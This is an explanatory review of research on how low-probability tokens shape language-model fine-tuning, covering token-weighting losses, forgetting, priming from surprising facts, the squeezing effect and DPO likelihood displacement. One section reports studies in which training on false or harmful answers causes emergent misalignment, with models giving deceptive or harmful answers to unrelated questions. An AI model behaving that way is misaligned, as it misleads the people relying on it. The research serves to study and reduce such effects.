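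### A limit on every weight

Li and colleagues object that these methods never use negative weights, so they can shrink or enlarge the push towards a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it. If training on a token is harmful, the most they can do is give it a weight of zero. The argument concerns the direct gradient on that token's logits. Because tokens share the network's parameters, changing one token's weight can still make other tokens more or less likely.

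Their alternative, SCALE, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then freezes both the original model and the change it has learned. Small gates in each part of the network then scale that change separately for each token. A gate of zero switches the change off, a negative gate reverses it, and a gate above one strengthens it. Training sets the gates to make the model's predictions less uncertain, without using the correct answers. The paper's analysis shows that this helps only if the model already leans towards the right answer, because otherwise the gates make it more confident in a wrong one.

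SCALE raised the average maths score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 37.8%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 32.8% for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the gates and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks, which inflates SCALE's result. Entropy weighting scored 14.4%, which is unsurprising because it is meant to preserve other abilities. There was little forgetting to prevent in this experiment, since ordinary fine-tuning raised the average general score of all three models.

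The table gathers one result for each approach, compared with ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiment.

| Source | Weight on each token's loss | Setting | Result against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | p | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five maths tests | 31.6 against 18.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | p | Llama-3.1-8B, ten medical tests | 38.6 against 47.4 |
| Diao and colleagues | Entropy of the top 20 tokens, divided by ln 20 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths training | Maths 69.3 against 69.4; general loss 1.0 against 4.6 |
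| Sabbaghi and colleagues | p · max(0, 2.59 − log-odds(p)) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 66.2 against 61.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 1, followed by learned gates | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five maths tests | 37.8 against 15.5 |

### Changing the source of the text

All these methods keep the training text and change how much each token counts. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, instead changed where the text came from. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic task called Countdown, and measured how the models' other abilities changed.

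When Llama 3.1 8B learned Countdown from a larger model's answers, its Countdown score rose by 25.5 points, but its average on the other tasks fell by 36.4. When it was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares responses to the same prompt, it gained 60.4 points on Countdown and lost nothing on the other tasks.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed the differences one at a time. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but dropping it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare each response with the others. Models trained with it learned less than with GRPO but still forgot far less than with supervised fine-tuning. This left on-policy data as the main explanation.

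The training data also had to be updated during training. Forgetting was still severe when the researchers sampled all of the models' own correct answers before fine-tuning began. When the models instead generated new answers at the start of each epoch, they matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the target task with little or no forgetting.

At the first training step, the average gradient for a given prompt from a model's own correct answers points in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones. The methods then diverge because the model changes while training reuses the same stored answers every epoch. This helps explain why it matters whether the answers are sampled from the current model.

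Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with bell curves. When a single curve moved from old behaviour to new, imitation preserved slightly more of the old behaviour than reinforcement learning did. When the model had a separate curve for each, imitation pulled probability away from the old curve, while reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact. The advantage of on-policy learning may therefore depend on whether the model can keep old and new behaviour separate.

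*RL's Razor* (2025) gives another account, which links forgetting to how far a model's output distribution moves from its starting point. It holds that on-policy learning tends to find the solution nearest that point. The InfoSFT derivation relies on the same link when it limits how far the distribution moves, but Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments.

### Forgetting from correct answers

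Training on text unlike the model's own can cause forgetting even if every training answer is right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very simple model. Each prompt is a list of numbers, and each possible answer is a single token with its own weights. An answer has one of two meanings, and each meaning has M interchangeable wordings, just as "4" and "four" are wordings of the same number. The teacher always gives the right meaning but uses some wordings more often than others. Reinforcement learning rewards any wording of the right meaning.

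If the model starts with no preference among wordings, reinforcement learning with exact gradients keeps it that way. Imitation teaches it the teacher's preference. Apart from a component along the direction that separates the two meanings, the average step changes the weights of wording a by

(step size / 2) · (ρ(a) − 1/M) · μ

where ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses that wording for its meaning and μ is the average prompt in the new task. With six wordings and a teacher who always uses the same one, the favoured wording moves by +5/12 of the step size times μ, and each of the others by −1/12.

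The favoured wording therefore scores higher on any prompt that resembles the new task's average, including prompts for which its meaning is wrong. If the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, the favoured wording can overtake the correct answer. Liang and colleagues prove that this causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof covers only a limited period of training, and the errors disappear if imitation continues long enough in sufficiently small steps. The result shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but because it concerns a linear model with one-token answers, it doesn't establish how much of the forgetting in a real language model comes from style.

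### Large gradients or different data?

The two explanations are hard to separate because the tokens with the largest gradients are also those where the data and the model differ most. The masking pilot by Diao and colleagues fits both explanations because it removed large gradients and also made the remaining training text more like the model's own.

The simple model of Liang and colleagues separates the effect of gradient length from that of the teacher's preference for one wording. While the learner gives all wordings equal probability, a teacher that varies its wording evenly produces gradients of the same length as one that always uses the same wording. With the even teacher, however, the gradients towards different wordings cancel on average, and in simulations the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning vanished when the learner trained on averaged gradients. Because individual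 gradients were equally long in both cases, the teacher's preference must have caused the forgetting.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies the gradient on each token by the token's probability, p, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual gradient. If large gradients from unlikely tokens were the main cause of forgetting in real language models, this method should reliably reduce it. In the maths experiments of Diao and colleagues, it did so for only one of three models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 3.0 points of general ability instead of 4.6, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 4.1 instead of 3.2, and GLM4-9B lost 8.4 instead of 6.0. Diao and colleagues suggest that weights based only on probability risk amplifying confident conflicts, where the model strongly favours a different token, but multiplying by p shrinks those gradients too. A better explanation may be that the Adam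 optimiser restores much of the overall step size, so the method shifts influence to other tokens instead of making the whole update smaller.

*Retaining by Doing* provides similar evidence. Models that trained on a fixed set of their own samples still forgot, even though such samples contain few confident conflicts at the start of training. Together, these results make gradient size alone a poor explanation for forgetting. Unlikely tokens matter mainly because they keep pulling the model towards a distribution unlike its own, and the entropy results suggest that this pull does most harm where the model was already confident.

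### The cost of down-weighting

Some unlikely tokens are ones the developer wants the model to learn. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions that begin with a special marker and then a reasoning trace. The model initially gave the marker a very low probability. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the format, but InfoSFT and Dynamic Fine-Tuning did not. Before this training, the model scored 16.3% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 20.0%, while InfoSFT lowered it to 13.8% and Dynamic Fine-Tuning to 8.8%.

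Diao and colleagues saw a similar loss of learning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the maths score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 22.7 points, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it by about half as much. When the team masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the maths score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell to 65.6, below its score before training. The tokens in that group that the model already predicted correctly produce almost no gradient, so the loss probably came from masking the conflicting ones.

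One remedy is to teach the unfamiliar tokens first. In the AIME experiment, one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning followed by one of InfoSFT scored 20.8%, slightly better than two ordinary epochs, though the latter did better on an easier competition. Xie and colleagues use a second model as a teacher. When the target is unlikely, their loss puts less weight on copying it and more on matching a blend of the model's own predictions and the teacher's. This method had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested, including the medical one in which weighting by p had failed, but it requires a teacher that has the knowledge the model lacks.

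Neither remedy removes the basic conflict when training is meant to change the model's existing answers. Diao and colleagues advise against using entropy weighting to correct outdated facts. If a model assigns high probability to the old answer, its entropy is low where the new answer should go, so the weighting suppresses the correction. The weighting also preserves confident errors, because entropy measures confidence rather than correctness.

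## Does learning a surprising fact change unrelated answers?

A model that learns a surprising fact often starts using part of it in answers where it doesn't belong. This problem is separate from forgetting. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call it priming, a psychology term for the influence of one experience on the response to the next. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, the probability of a single word before training predicted how strongly the model would misuse it afterwards. The size of the gradient probably doesn't fully explain this relationship.

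### The Outlandish dataset

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate most of Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which appears only in the last sentence. The keywords are three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti).

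Every keyword has 110 texts, 10 in each of 11 categories. The categories run from plain facts through dull stories, exaggerations, fantasies and falsehoods to randomly scrambled words. For example, one plain fact is that most American states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree, while one falsehood describes a compass that measures the temperature of a geyser and points to the nearest haggis.

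Sun and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each Outlandish text, using the ordinary next-token loss. Each copy was already training on either instructions with responses or Wikipedia articles, in minibatches of eight examples. The Outlandish text replaced one of the eight examples in 20 consecutive minibatches of instructions or 40 of Wikipedia articles. They repeated all 1,320 runs for several models, including two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-7B.

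One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, the model also called sand, human skin and polluted water vermilion. It described the water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

### Scoring memorisation and priming

Two scores separate learning the text from misapplying it. Both compare the keyword's probability before and after training:

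memorisation = P_after(keyword | its original context) / P_before(keyword | its original context)

priming = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

The test prompts share the keyword's theme but have no logical connection with the text. For "vermilion", they include unfinished sentences about the colour of sand and of polluted water.

A ratio can make a small change look large. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand after a prompt, the ratio is 100, but the model will still almost never produce the word. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled ten tokens after each prompt and counted how often the keyword appeared. The results were similar.

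A ratio could also create a false pattern, because words that start out improbable have more room to rise. But all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities, so any difference in priming between two "vermilion" texts must come from the probabilities after training.

### What predicts priming

Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text before training, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The keyword's probability in its context correlated most consistently with later priming. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about 0.001 and caused very little when it was higher.

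The pattern held for all 12 keywords, in every model family, and during both kinds of training. Three appearances of the text were enough to produce it, even when the text appeared only once every 20 minibatches. When a model was trained on two texts with different themes at once, each text caused as much priming as it did alone.

Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it had a much weaker effect. Although the prompt included an instruction to accept the story as true, the keyword's probability clearly predicted priming for only a few keywords, such as "electrician". The strong relationship therefore depends on changing the weights.

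Learning about vermilion made the word much more likely in sentences about other colours, but this priming was far weaker in sentences about countries or jobs. Training evidently raises the keyword's logit most in contexts that resemble the one in the text, rather than equally in all contexts.

### Gradient size does not explain the threshold

The size of the gradient on a keyword's logit in a single update does not explain why improbable keywords cause priming. That gradient barely grows once the keyword's probability falls below about 0.1, so if its size caused priming, a keyword at 0.1 would cause nearly as much as one at 0.001. Instead, priming starts at roughly the probability where the gradient levels off.

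The total increase needed in the keyword's logit is a better candidate explanation. If the other logits stay fixed, reaching a probability of one half takes a logit increase of 2.2 from a probability of 0.1, 6.9 from 0.001 and 11.5 from 0.00001. When the keyword starts at a lower probability, training pushes its logit up strongly for more steps, so the total push over 20 steps is larger.

Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea by tracking the memorisation and priming scores over the first five training steps. If priming is a by-product of memorising the text, the two scores should rise together. They did in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM-2, also differed from it, so architecture alone can't explain the differences between models. The test covers only the start of training, but it suggests that memorisation explains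 at most part of the priming, and the researchers write that "the mechanism still eludes us".

Texts with improbable keywords also tend to be stranger in other ways, and any of those differences might cause the priming instead. Testing whether low probability itself causes priming requires changing the keyword's probability while keeping the fact the same.

### Adding stepping stones

Sun and colleagues tried this with a method they call stepping-stone augmentation. They first identify a text whose keyword has a very low probability. A language model then rewrites the text, keeping the content but leading up to the keyword with explanations and a closely related word. The model being trained learns from this new version, which uses the keyword only once, at the end.

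In one original text, the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. In the rewritten version, it is "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". The description before "vermilion" makes that word much less surprising to the model, and some of the surprise moves to "red-orange".

The researchers applied the method to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The rewriting sharply raised the keyword's probability and cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original statement. Some improvement was likely by chance because the texts were chosen for their high priming, but two other kinds of rewriting, which rearranged the sentences or spelled out the fact's consequences, reduced priming less.

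This is the best evidence that the keyword's improbability helps cause priming, but it isn't conclusive, because the rewriting also changes the words just before the keyword. The original teaches the model to output "vermilion" right after a phrase about the colour of something, which is also how the test prompts end, while the new version teaches it to output "vermilion" after "red-orange". The priming score also measures only the keyword, so it would miss any new tendency to describe sand or water as red-orange.

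### Discarding the largest changes

The second remedy edits the model's weights after training instead of changing the text. Sun and colleagues found it by accident while checking how much of an update a model needs. Keeping only the largest 15% of the weight changes preserved both memorisation and priming, as they expected from earlier research on sparse updates. Keeping the next largest 15% instead reduced priming, so they tried removing the largest changes and keeping the rest.

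The procedure, called ignore-top-k, saves the weights before the text first appears, trains for 20 steps, and calculates how much each weight has changed. Within each group of weights, it then cancels the largest 8% of the changes and keeps the rest. Cancelling only the largest 4% reduced priming mildly.

| Model | Fall in priming with stepping stones | Fall in priming with ignore-top-k |
|---|---|---|
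| PaLM-2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

Memorisation stayed largely intact in all three models, and PaLM-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Together, the two remedies account for the 50–95% reduction reported in the paper's abstract.

The result suggests that a model stores the fact redundantly, since either the largest weight changes or the remaining ones are enough to recall it, while priming relies more on the largest. Training used the Adam optimiser, which moves a weight furthest when its gradients keep pointing in the same direction, so the largest changes are not necessarily the ones with the largest gradients. The Outlandish text was the only example in all 20 minibatches, so the largest changes probably reflect its repetition as well as its surprise.

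Another, simpler explanation is that ignore-top-k just weakens the whole update. Suppose training raises the keyword's logit by 16 in its original context, taking its probability from 0.0001 to 0.999, and by 8 after an unrelated prompt, taking it from one in a million to 0.003. Shrinking both increases by a quarter would lower the first probability only to 0.94 but cut the second by 86%. Memorisation would look intact and priming would collapse, although no part of the update was specific to priming. Comparing ignore-top-k with an evenly scaled-down update would show whether removing the largest changes does more than weaken the update.

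### Scrambled text and the 2024 study

An earlier study by the same group complicates the link between improbability and priming. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also used a dataset called Outlandish, but this version was much smaller, with five invented facts, each phrased in at least 200 ways. One fact was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. Most of the experiments used PaLM-8B, an older Google model.

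After learning the mammal fact, the model also used the number 79 for mammals' running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. The researchers compared each invented fact with two texts containing the same keywords. A mundane version used the keywords sensibly, and a jumbled version kept the opening of the invented fact but scrambled the rest. Both caused significantly less priming than the invented fact, and the model forgot both much sooner. The model remembered the invented facts for 10,000 training steps after it last saw them.

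The mundane result fits the later finding because the keywords are less surprising in sensible sentences, but the jumbled result does not fit it. Scrambled words are extremely hard to predict, so if improbability alone caused priming, jumbled text should have caused at least as much priming as a coherent falsehood.

The difference may arise because training strengthens a word most in contexts like the one where the model learned it, and few real prompts resemble scrambled text. The weak priming across themes fits this explanation, as does the simple model of Liang and colleagues, in which a favoured wording spread to similar prompts. The evidence from scrambled text is limited to five facts, and the priming comparison used only a few prompts. Keyword probability still predicted priming across the whole 2025 dataset, which includes 120 scrambled texts.

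The two studies also seem to disagree about the largest weight changes. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that cancelling the largest 20% of the changes caused by an invented fact completely erased the model's ability to predict its keywords. In 2025, cancelling the largest 8% left memorisation mostly intact. The larger cut may explain the difference, as may the way each study measured memory. The 2024 study counted a keyword as remembered only if it was the model's top prediction. A keyword whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 fails that test but has a memorisation score of 1,000 in the 2025 study.

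The 2024 remedy was the reverse of the later one. Every 500 steps, it kept only the largest 15% of the model's weight changes, which erased the invented fact and largely preserved performance on the main task. The fact appeared at most about once every 25 steps, so most of the largest changes probably came from the other training data. In the later experiments, the text appeared at every step. Whether the largest changes carry a surprising fact therefore depends on how often the model sees it, so neither cut-off is a general rule for removing unwanted knowledge.

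### From stray words to broader behaviour

Priming makes one word appear where it doesn't belong. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can have a much wider effect, called emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on merely false answers can also cause emergent misalignment, and whether the effect grows as the model finds those answers less believable.

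The researchers generated wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For example, the lowest level includes the answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and the highest includes the answer that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on the answers at each level in each subject.

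The researchers measured the original model's beliefs before training with multiple-choice questions that offered the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer's letter, averaged over different orderings. The less probable the kind of answer used in training, the more misaligned the model became. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability.

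This is only an indirect test of prior probability, because the probability of a letter in a quiz differs from the probability of the training text, which also depends on wording. The least believable answers were also the most wrong, so the correlation can't show which property caused the damage. The study also doesn't relate the outcome to gradient size. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the damage to a conflict inside the model, which produced the wrong answers after training but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

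A second experiment compared two training datasets for each of 12 false claims, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. The researchers generated the answers in the first dataset by instructing a model to assert the claim without admitting that it was false. For the second, they described to the model a coherent world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training. The second dataset caused less misalignment than the first for all 12 claims on one set of questions and for 11 on the other.

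The result resembles the stepping-stone finding, since a false claim spread less when the surrounding text supported it. But the researchers here measured belief from the model's internal activations rather than from probabilities, so they did not show that the supported claims were less surprising.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment generally increased as models learned harmful training data better, as measured by a lower loss on that data. This loss reflects the data's probability after training rather than before it. A fair test of the effect of prior improbability would therefore compare datasets that the model had learned equally well.

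Another way to test the idea is to make the unwanted responses less surprising during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) does this by adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, which narrows the gap between what the model would already do and what the examples teach. Models trained this way show less of the behaviour once the prompt is removed. Changes in log-probabilities support the explanation that training puts less pressure on them to behave that way in general. Only prompts whose meaning fits the behaviour have this effect.

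## Where does the probability go when an unlikely output is pushed down?

When training pushes down an unlikely token, most of its probability goes to the token that was already most likely. That token often gains far more than the unlikely one loses, and the difference comes from tokens with probabilities in between. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved part of it for a simple model and found signs of it in language models during preference training.

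### One step against an unlikely token

A negative update moves the logits against the gradient of the target's log-probability. With a step size of η, the changes are

target y: −η(1 − p_y)

every other token i: +η p_i

When training pushes down an unlikely token, its logit falls by nearly the full step, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability. The logit of a token with probability 0.70 rises ten times as much as that of a token with probability 0.07.

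Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains why the probability goes mainly to the most likely token. Training can make a token less likely by lowering its own logit or by raising the sum in the softmax denominator. A small increase in a logit raises that sum most when the logit belongs to the most likely token.

The table shows one negative step of size one on a five-token vocabulary, with three different targets.

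| Token | Before | After a step against E | After a step against B | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.801 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.086 |
| D | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

The step against E lowers E's probability by only 0.0008 but raises A's by 0.101. 99% of that gain comes from B, C and D, although the training example did not involve them. Two more steps against E would raise A's probability to 0.95.

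When the penalised token's probability is close to zero, the other logits rise by almost the same amounts whichever token it is. Penalising any unlikely token therefore has the same side effect of sharpening the preferences the model already had.

The step against B is closer to what one would expect, since B's loss of 0.144 accounts for 81% of A's gain of 0.178. When the step is against A, every other token gains probability.

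Real training steps are much smaller than these. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, derived a rule for small steps while studying on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model scores each token. After a small negative update on token y, another token i gains only if

p_i > (sum of all the squared probabilities) − p_y

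In the example, the squared probabilities add up to 0.536. The threshold is 0.535 when E is the target and 0.336 when B is, so only A gains in both cases. When A is the target, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. With very small steps, A still gains about 75 times what E loses, so the large step in the example doesn't cause the imbalance.

### Two guarantees and three trends

Ren and Sutherland prove that penalising a token always makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the remaining tokens more likely, whatever the starting probabilities and step size. The penalised token's logit is the only one that falls, so its share of the softmax sum must shrink. The logit of the most likely remaining token rises at least as much as any other, so its share must grow.

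They also write that the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into that one token, but the proof doesn't establish this. For example, if all tokens start out equally likely, pushing one down raises all the others equally.

The three trends have no such guarantee:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The more concentrated the prediction, the fewer tokens gain. In a very concentrated one, only the top token does.
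- The less likely the target, the stronger the squeezing.

The small-step rule accounts for all three. Only tokens with probabilities above the threshold gain, which favours likely tokens. Concentration raises the threshold because the sum of squared probabilities rises from near zero, when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, to near one, when a single token has nearly all of it. A less likely target also raises the threshold, because the rule subtracts the target's probability from that sum.

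The third trend holds only partly in the five-token example. C and D fall further when E is the target than when B is. But Ren and Sutherland also expect the top token to gain more when the target is less likely, and A gains less when E is the target, because B had much more probability to lose than E.

A small classifier with 50 classes and random weights illustrated the trends. When every class started at about 2%, a negative update on one of them spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a second setup, the weights made classes 5 to 11 fairly likely. Penalising class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and barely changed the others. Penalising class 42, which started at about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026)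 reproduced these cases and again found extreme squeezing when the penalised class was unlikely.

The last two cases resemble on-policy and off-policy training, because a rejected response from a person or another model contains tokens like class 42 more often than one the model sampled itself.

### How an update reaches other responses

So far the update and its effects have concerned a single prediction, but predictions in every context, meaning the prompt plus the response so far, share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland describe how training in one context, u, changes the log-probabilities in another, o, with a product of three parts:

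change at o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

The residual G is the predicted probabilities in the training context minus the one-hot target. It sets the direction and strength of the push, and a negative update reverses its sign.

The similarity kernel K measures how similarly the logits in the two contexts depend on the network's weights. The more they depend on the same weights in the same way, the more of the push carries over.

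A depends only on the model's current prediction in context o. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, accounting for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, the kernel carries the effect of training on one image over to images the network processes similarly. Training on a 4 therefore also makes the classifier more likely to label a 9 as a 4. The five-token example is the special case in which the two contexts are the same and the kernel leaves the push unchanged.

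To test the framework on language models, Ren and Sutherland took 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and the preferred response with its words shuffled.

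In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, the log-likelihood of those responses rose throughout. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses and the rephrasings rose slightly at first and then fell. Under the framework, this reversal happens because similar text initially shares some of the upward push, but the push weakens as the model learns its targets, while the preferred response keeps taking probability from everything else. The log-likelihood of shuffled words, which resemble none of the training text, fell from the start.

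By contrast, the log-likelihood of preferred answers to *other* training questions kept rising even after the wrong prompt, because the model was also learning them after the right one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this contributes to hallucination in which a model answers one question with material it learned from another. Their idea fits the priming experiments with surprising facts, but they measured the probability of misplaced answers, not how often the models produced false ones.

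The kernel does not always measure similarity in meaning. When the researchers trained models on one response written by ChatGPT, other ChatGPT responses became more likely regardless of topic, apparently because their shared style made them strongly similar under the kernel.

### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pushes up the probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. Nearly everything they tracked became less likely. The preferred response's probability rose briefly in several models before it fell too. The rejected response's probability fell faster, so the models still got better at distinguishing the two.

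To find where the probability went, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response, given the actual text up to that point. The average log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the preferred responses from −130 to −90. The top tokens may not form a sensible sentence, because each is the most likely continuation of the preferred response rather than of the previous top tokens.

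This finding alone is weak evidence for squeezing, because probabilities sum to one and something has to gain when most tokens lose. The conditions that made probabilities fall faster are more informative. After ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers switched to DPO at the same learning rate, and the probabilities of most responses began to fall much faster. Even shuffled words fell faster, although they resembled neither the preferred nor the rejected responses. More fine-tuning beforehand also made the later fall faster. That matches the second and third trends, because fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions and should leave rejected responses less likely.

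In the thesis, Ren also put random words after the prompt and tracked the model's top tokens there. Those tokens gained probability too, so the sharpening extended beyond text the model had trained on.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rejected response's low probability, because longer fine-tuning also changes many other things about a model. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for preference training comes closer, since it makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts.

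A sharpened model may also repeat itself. The thesis reproduces one reply that keeps returning to "thank you for using me!" and another that turns into a long string of questions beginning "What if it makes you". Ren attributes such repetition to squeezing, which keeps adding probability to tokens and phrases that are already likely. This is plausible, but the thesis gives examples rather than a count of how often it happened. *SPS* (2026) reports a similar sharpening and loss of diversity during reinforcement learning.

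### Do paired updates cancel out?

Suppose preference training raises token a and lowers token b in the same context with equal strength. The changes to the logits are

η(one-hot a − predicted probabilities) − η(one-hot b − predicted probabilities) = η(one-hot a − one-hot b)

The predicted probabilities cancel, so only the logits of a and b change and no squeezing remains. In the five-token example, pairing the step against E with an equal step towards B would lower A's probability to 0.52 instead of raising it to 0.80. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) concludes from this cancellation that squeezing cannot fully explain why preferred responses become less likely.

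In a thesis, Ren accepts the algebra but argues that the contexts soon stop matching. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts the first two words of each from identical text. After that, the positive and negative updates apply to different contexts, and they cancel only to the extent that those contexts are similar under the kernel. The less the responses have in common, the more squeezing could build up along their length.

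Ren tested this with a two-gram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, and a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Each preceding token had a fixed random feature vector, and training changed only the layer that turned those features into logits. Ren generated a positive and a negative sequence of equal length, choosing every token uniformly at random.

With positive updates alone, the model's predictions became flatter. When Ren added negative updates of the same strength, the predictions became more concentrated, although the top token sometimes changed during training. A positive update raises the probability of its target token, so updates with different targets spread the probability out. Negative updates all raise the probability of the same top token, even when their targets differ.

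The experiment shows that paired updates need not cancel, but it is less clear that squeezing explains the remaining effect. Both sequences came from the same uniform distribution, so the expected update was zero, and the model could learn only from chance differences between them. Those differences would push logits apart and concentrate the predictions even without squeezing. Comparing penalised tokens that started out likely with ones that started out unlikely would separate the two explanations.

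### A linear model and a stable kernel

The two guarantees assume a model whose inner layers are frozen, so that training changes only a linear output layer. In that model, an update changes the logits exactly as in the five-token example, with a step size equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. In a full network, the kernel can also change the direction in which the logits move, so the other tokens' logits need not rise in proportion to their probabilities.

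The explanation of longer training runs also assumes that the kernel is relatively stable. Its values may change, but an example that strongly influences one context at the start should still influence it more than others later. Ren and Sutherland computed the kernel directly for the digit classifier and found that the ranking of influences settled after the early epochs. Doing the same for language models required too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound from the observed changes in probability. This bound stayed fairly steady during both fine-tuning and DPO. According to the thesis, the analysis mostly considers the kernel's size and ignores its direction, and it becomes less reliable if training substantially changes the network's internal representations.

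Zhang and colleagues tested the theory's predictions for single tokens in real models. As predicted, training could greatly change an unlikely token's log-probability while barely changing its probability. The direction of the change was much less predictable, and a sampled token's probability moved in the intended direction only about half the time. When the researchers updated a single position alone, it did so close to 100% of the time, and this rate fell as they added more positions to the batch.

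The interference came from the weights that all positions share. In one set of 200 positions, a single end-of-text token accounted for 32% of the influence between positions. The student had produced it where the teacher gave it almost no probability, so it received a very large negative update. Even the guarantee that a penalised token becomes less likely can therefore fail for an individual token in an ordinary batch. Squeezing can still build up across a batch if many negative updates shift probability to the same top tokens. Whether it does depends on the kernel, which nobody has measured in full for a large language model.

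## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

Preference training can lower the probability of the responses it is meant to encourage, because the usual loss rewards only a growing gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. If both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster, the gap still grows. The drop in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Researchers have attributed it to the rejected response's low probability, to squeezing, and to similarity between the two responses. The evidence is strongest for similarity, although low probability can add to the problem.

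### The loss and its gradient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy saved just before preference training. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the margin is

margin = log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))

It measures how much further apart the two log-probabilities are than in the reference model. The loss is

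loss = −log σ(β · margin)

where β is a positive constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. DPO treats σ(β · margin) as the probability that a judge would prefer y⁺, so lowering the loss fits the model to the judge's choices. The gradient is

∇ loss = −w · (∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)), with w = β · σ(−β · margin)

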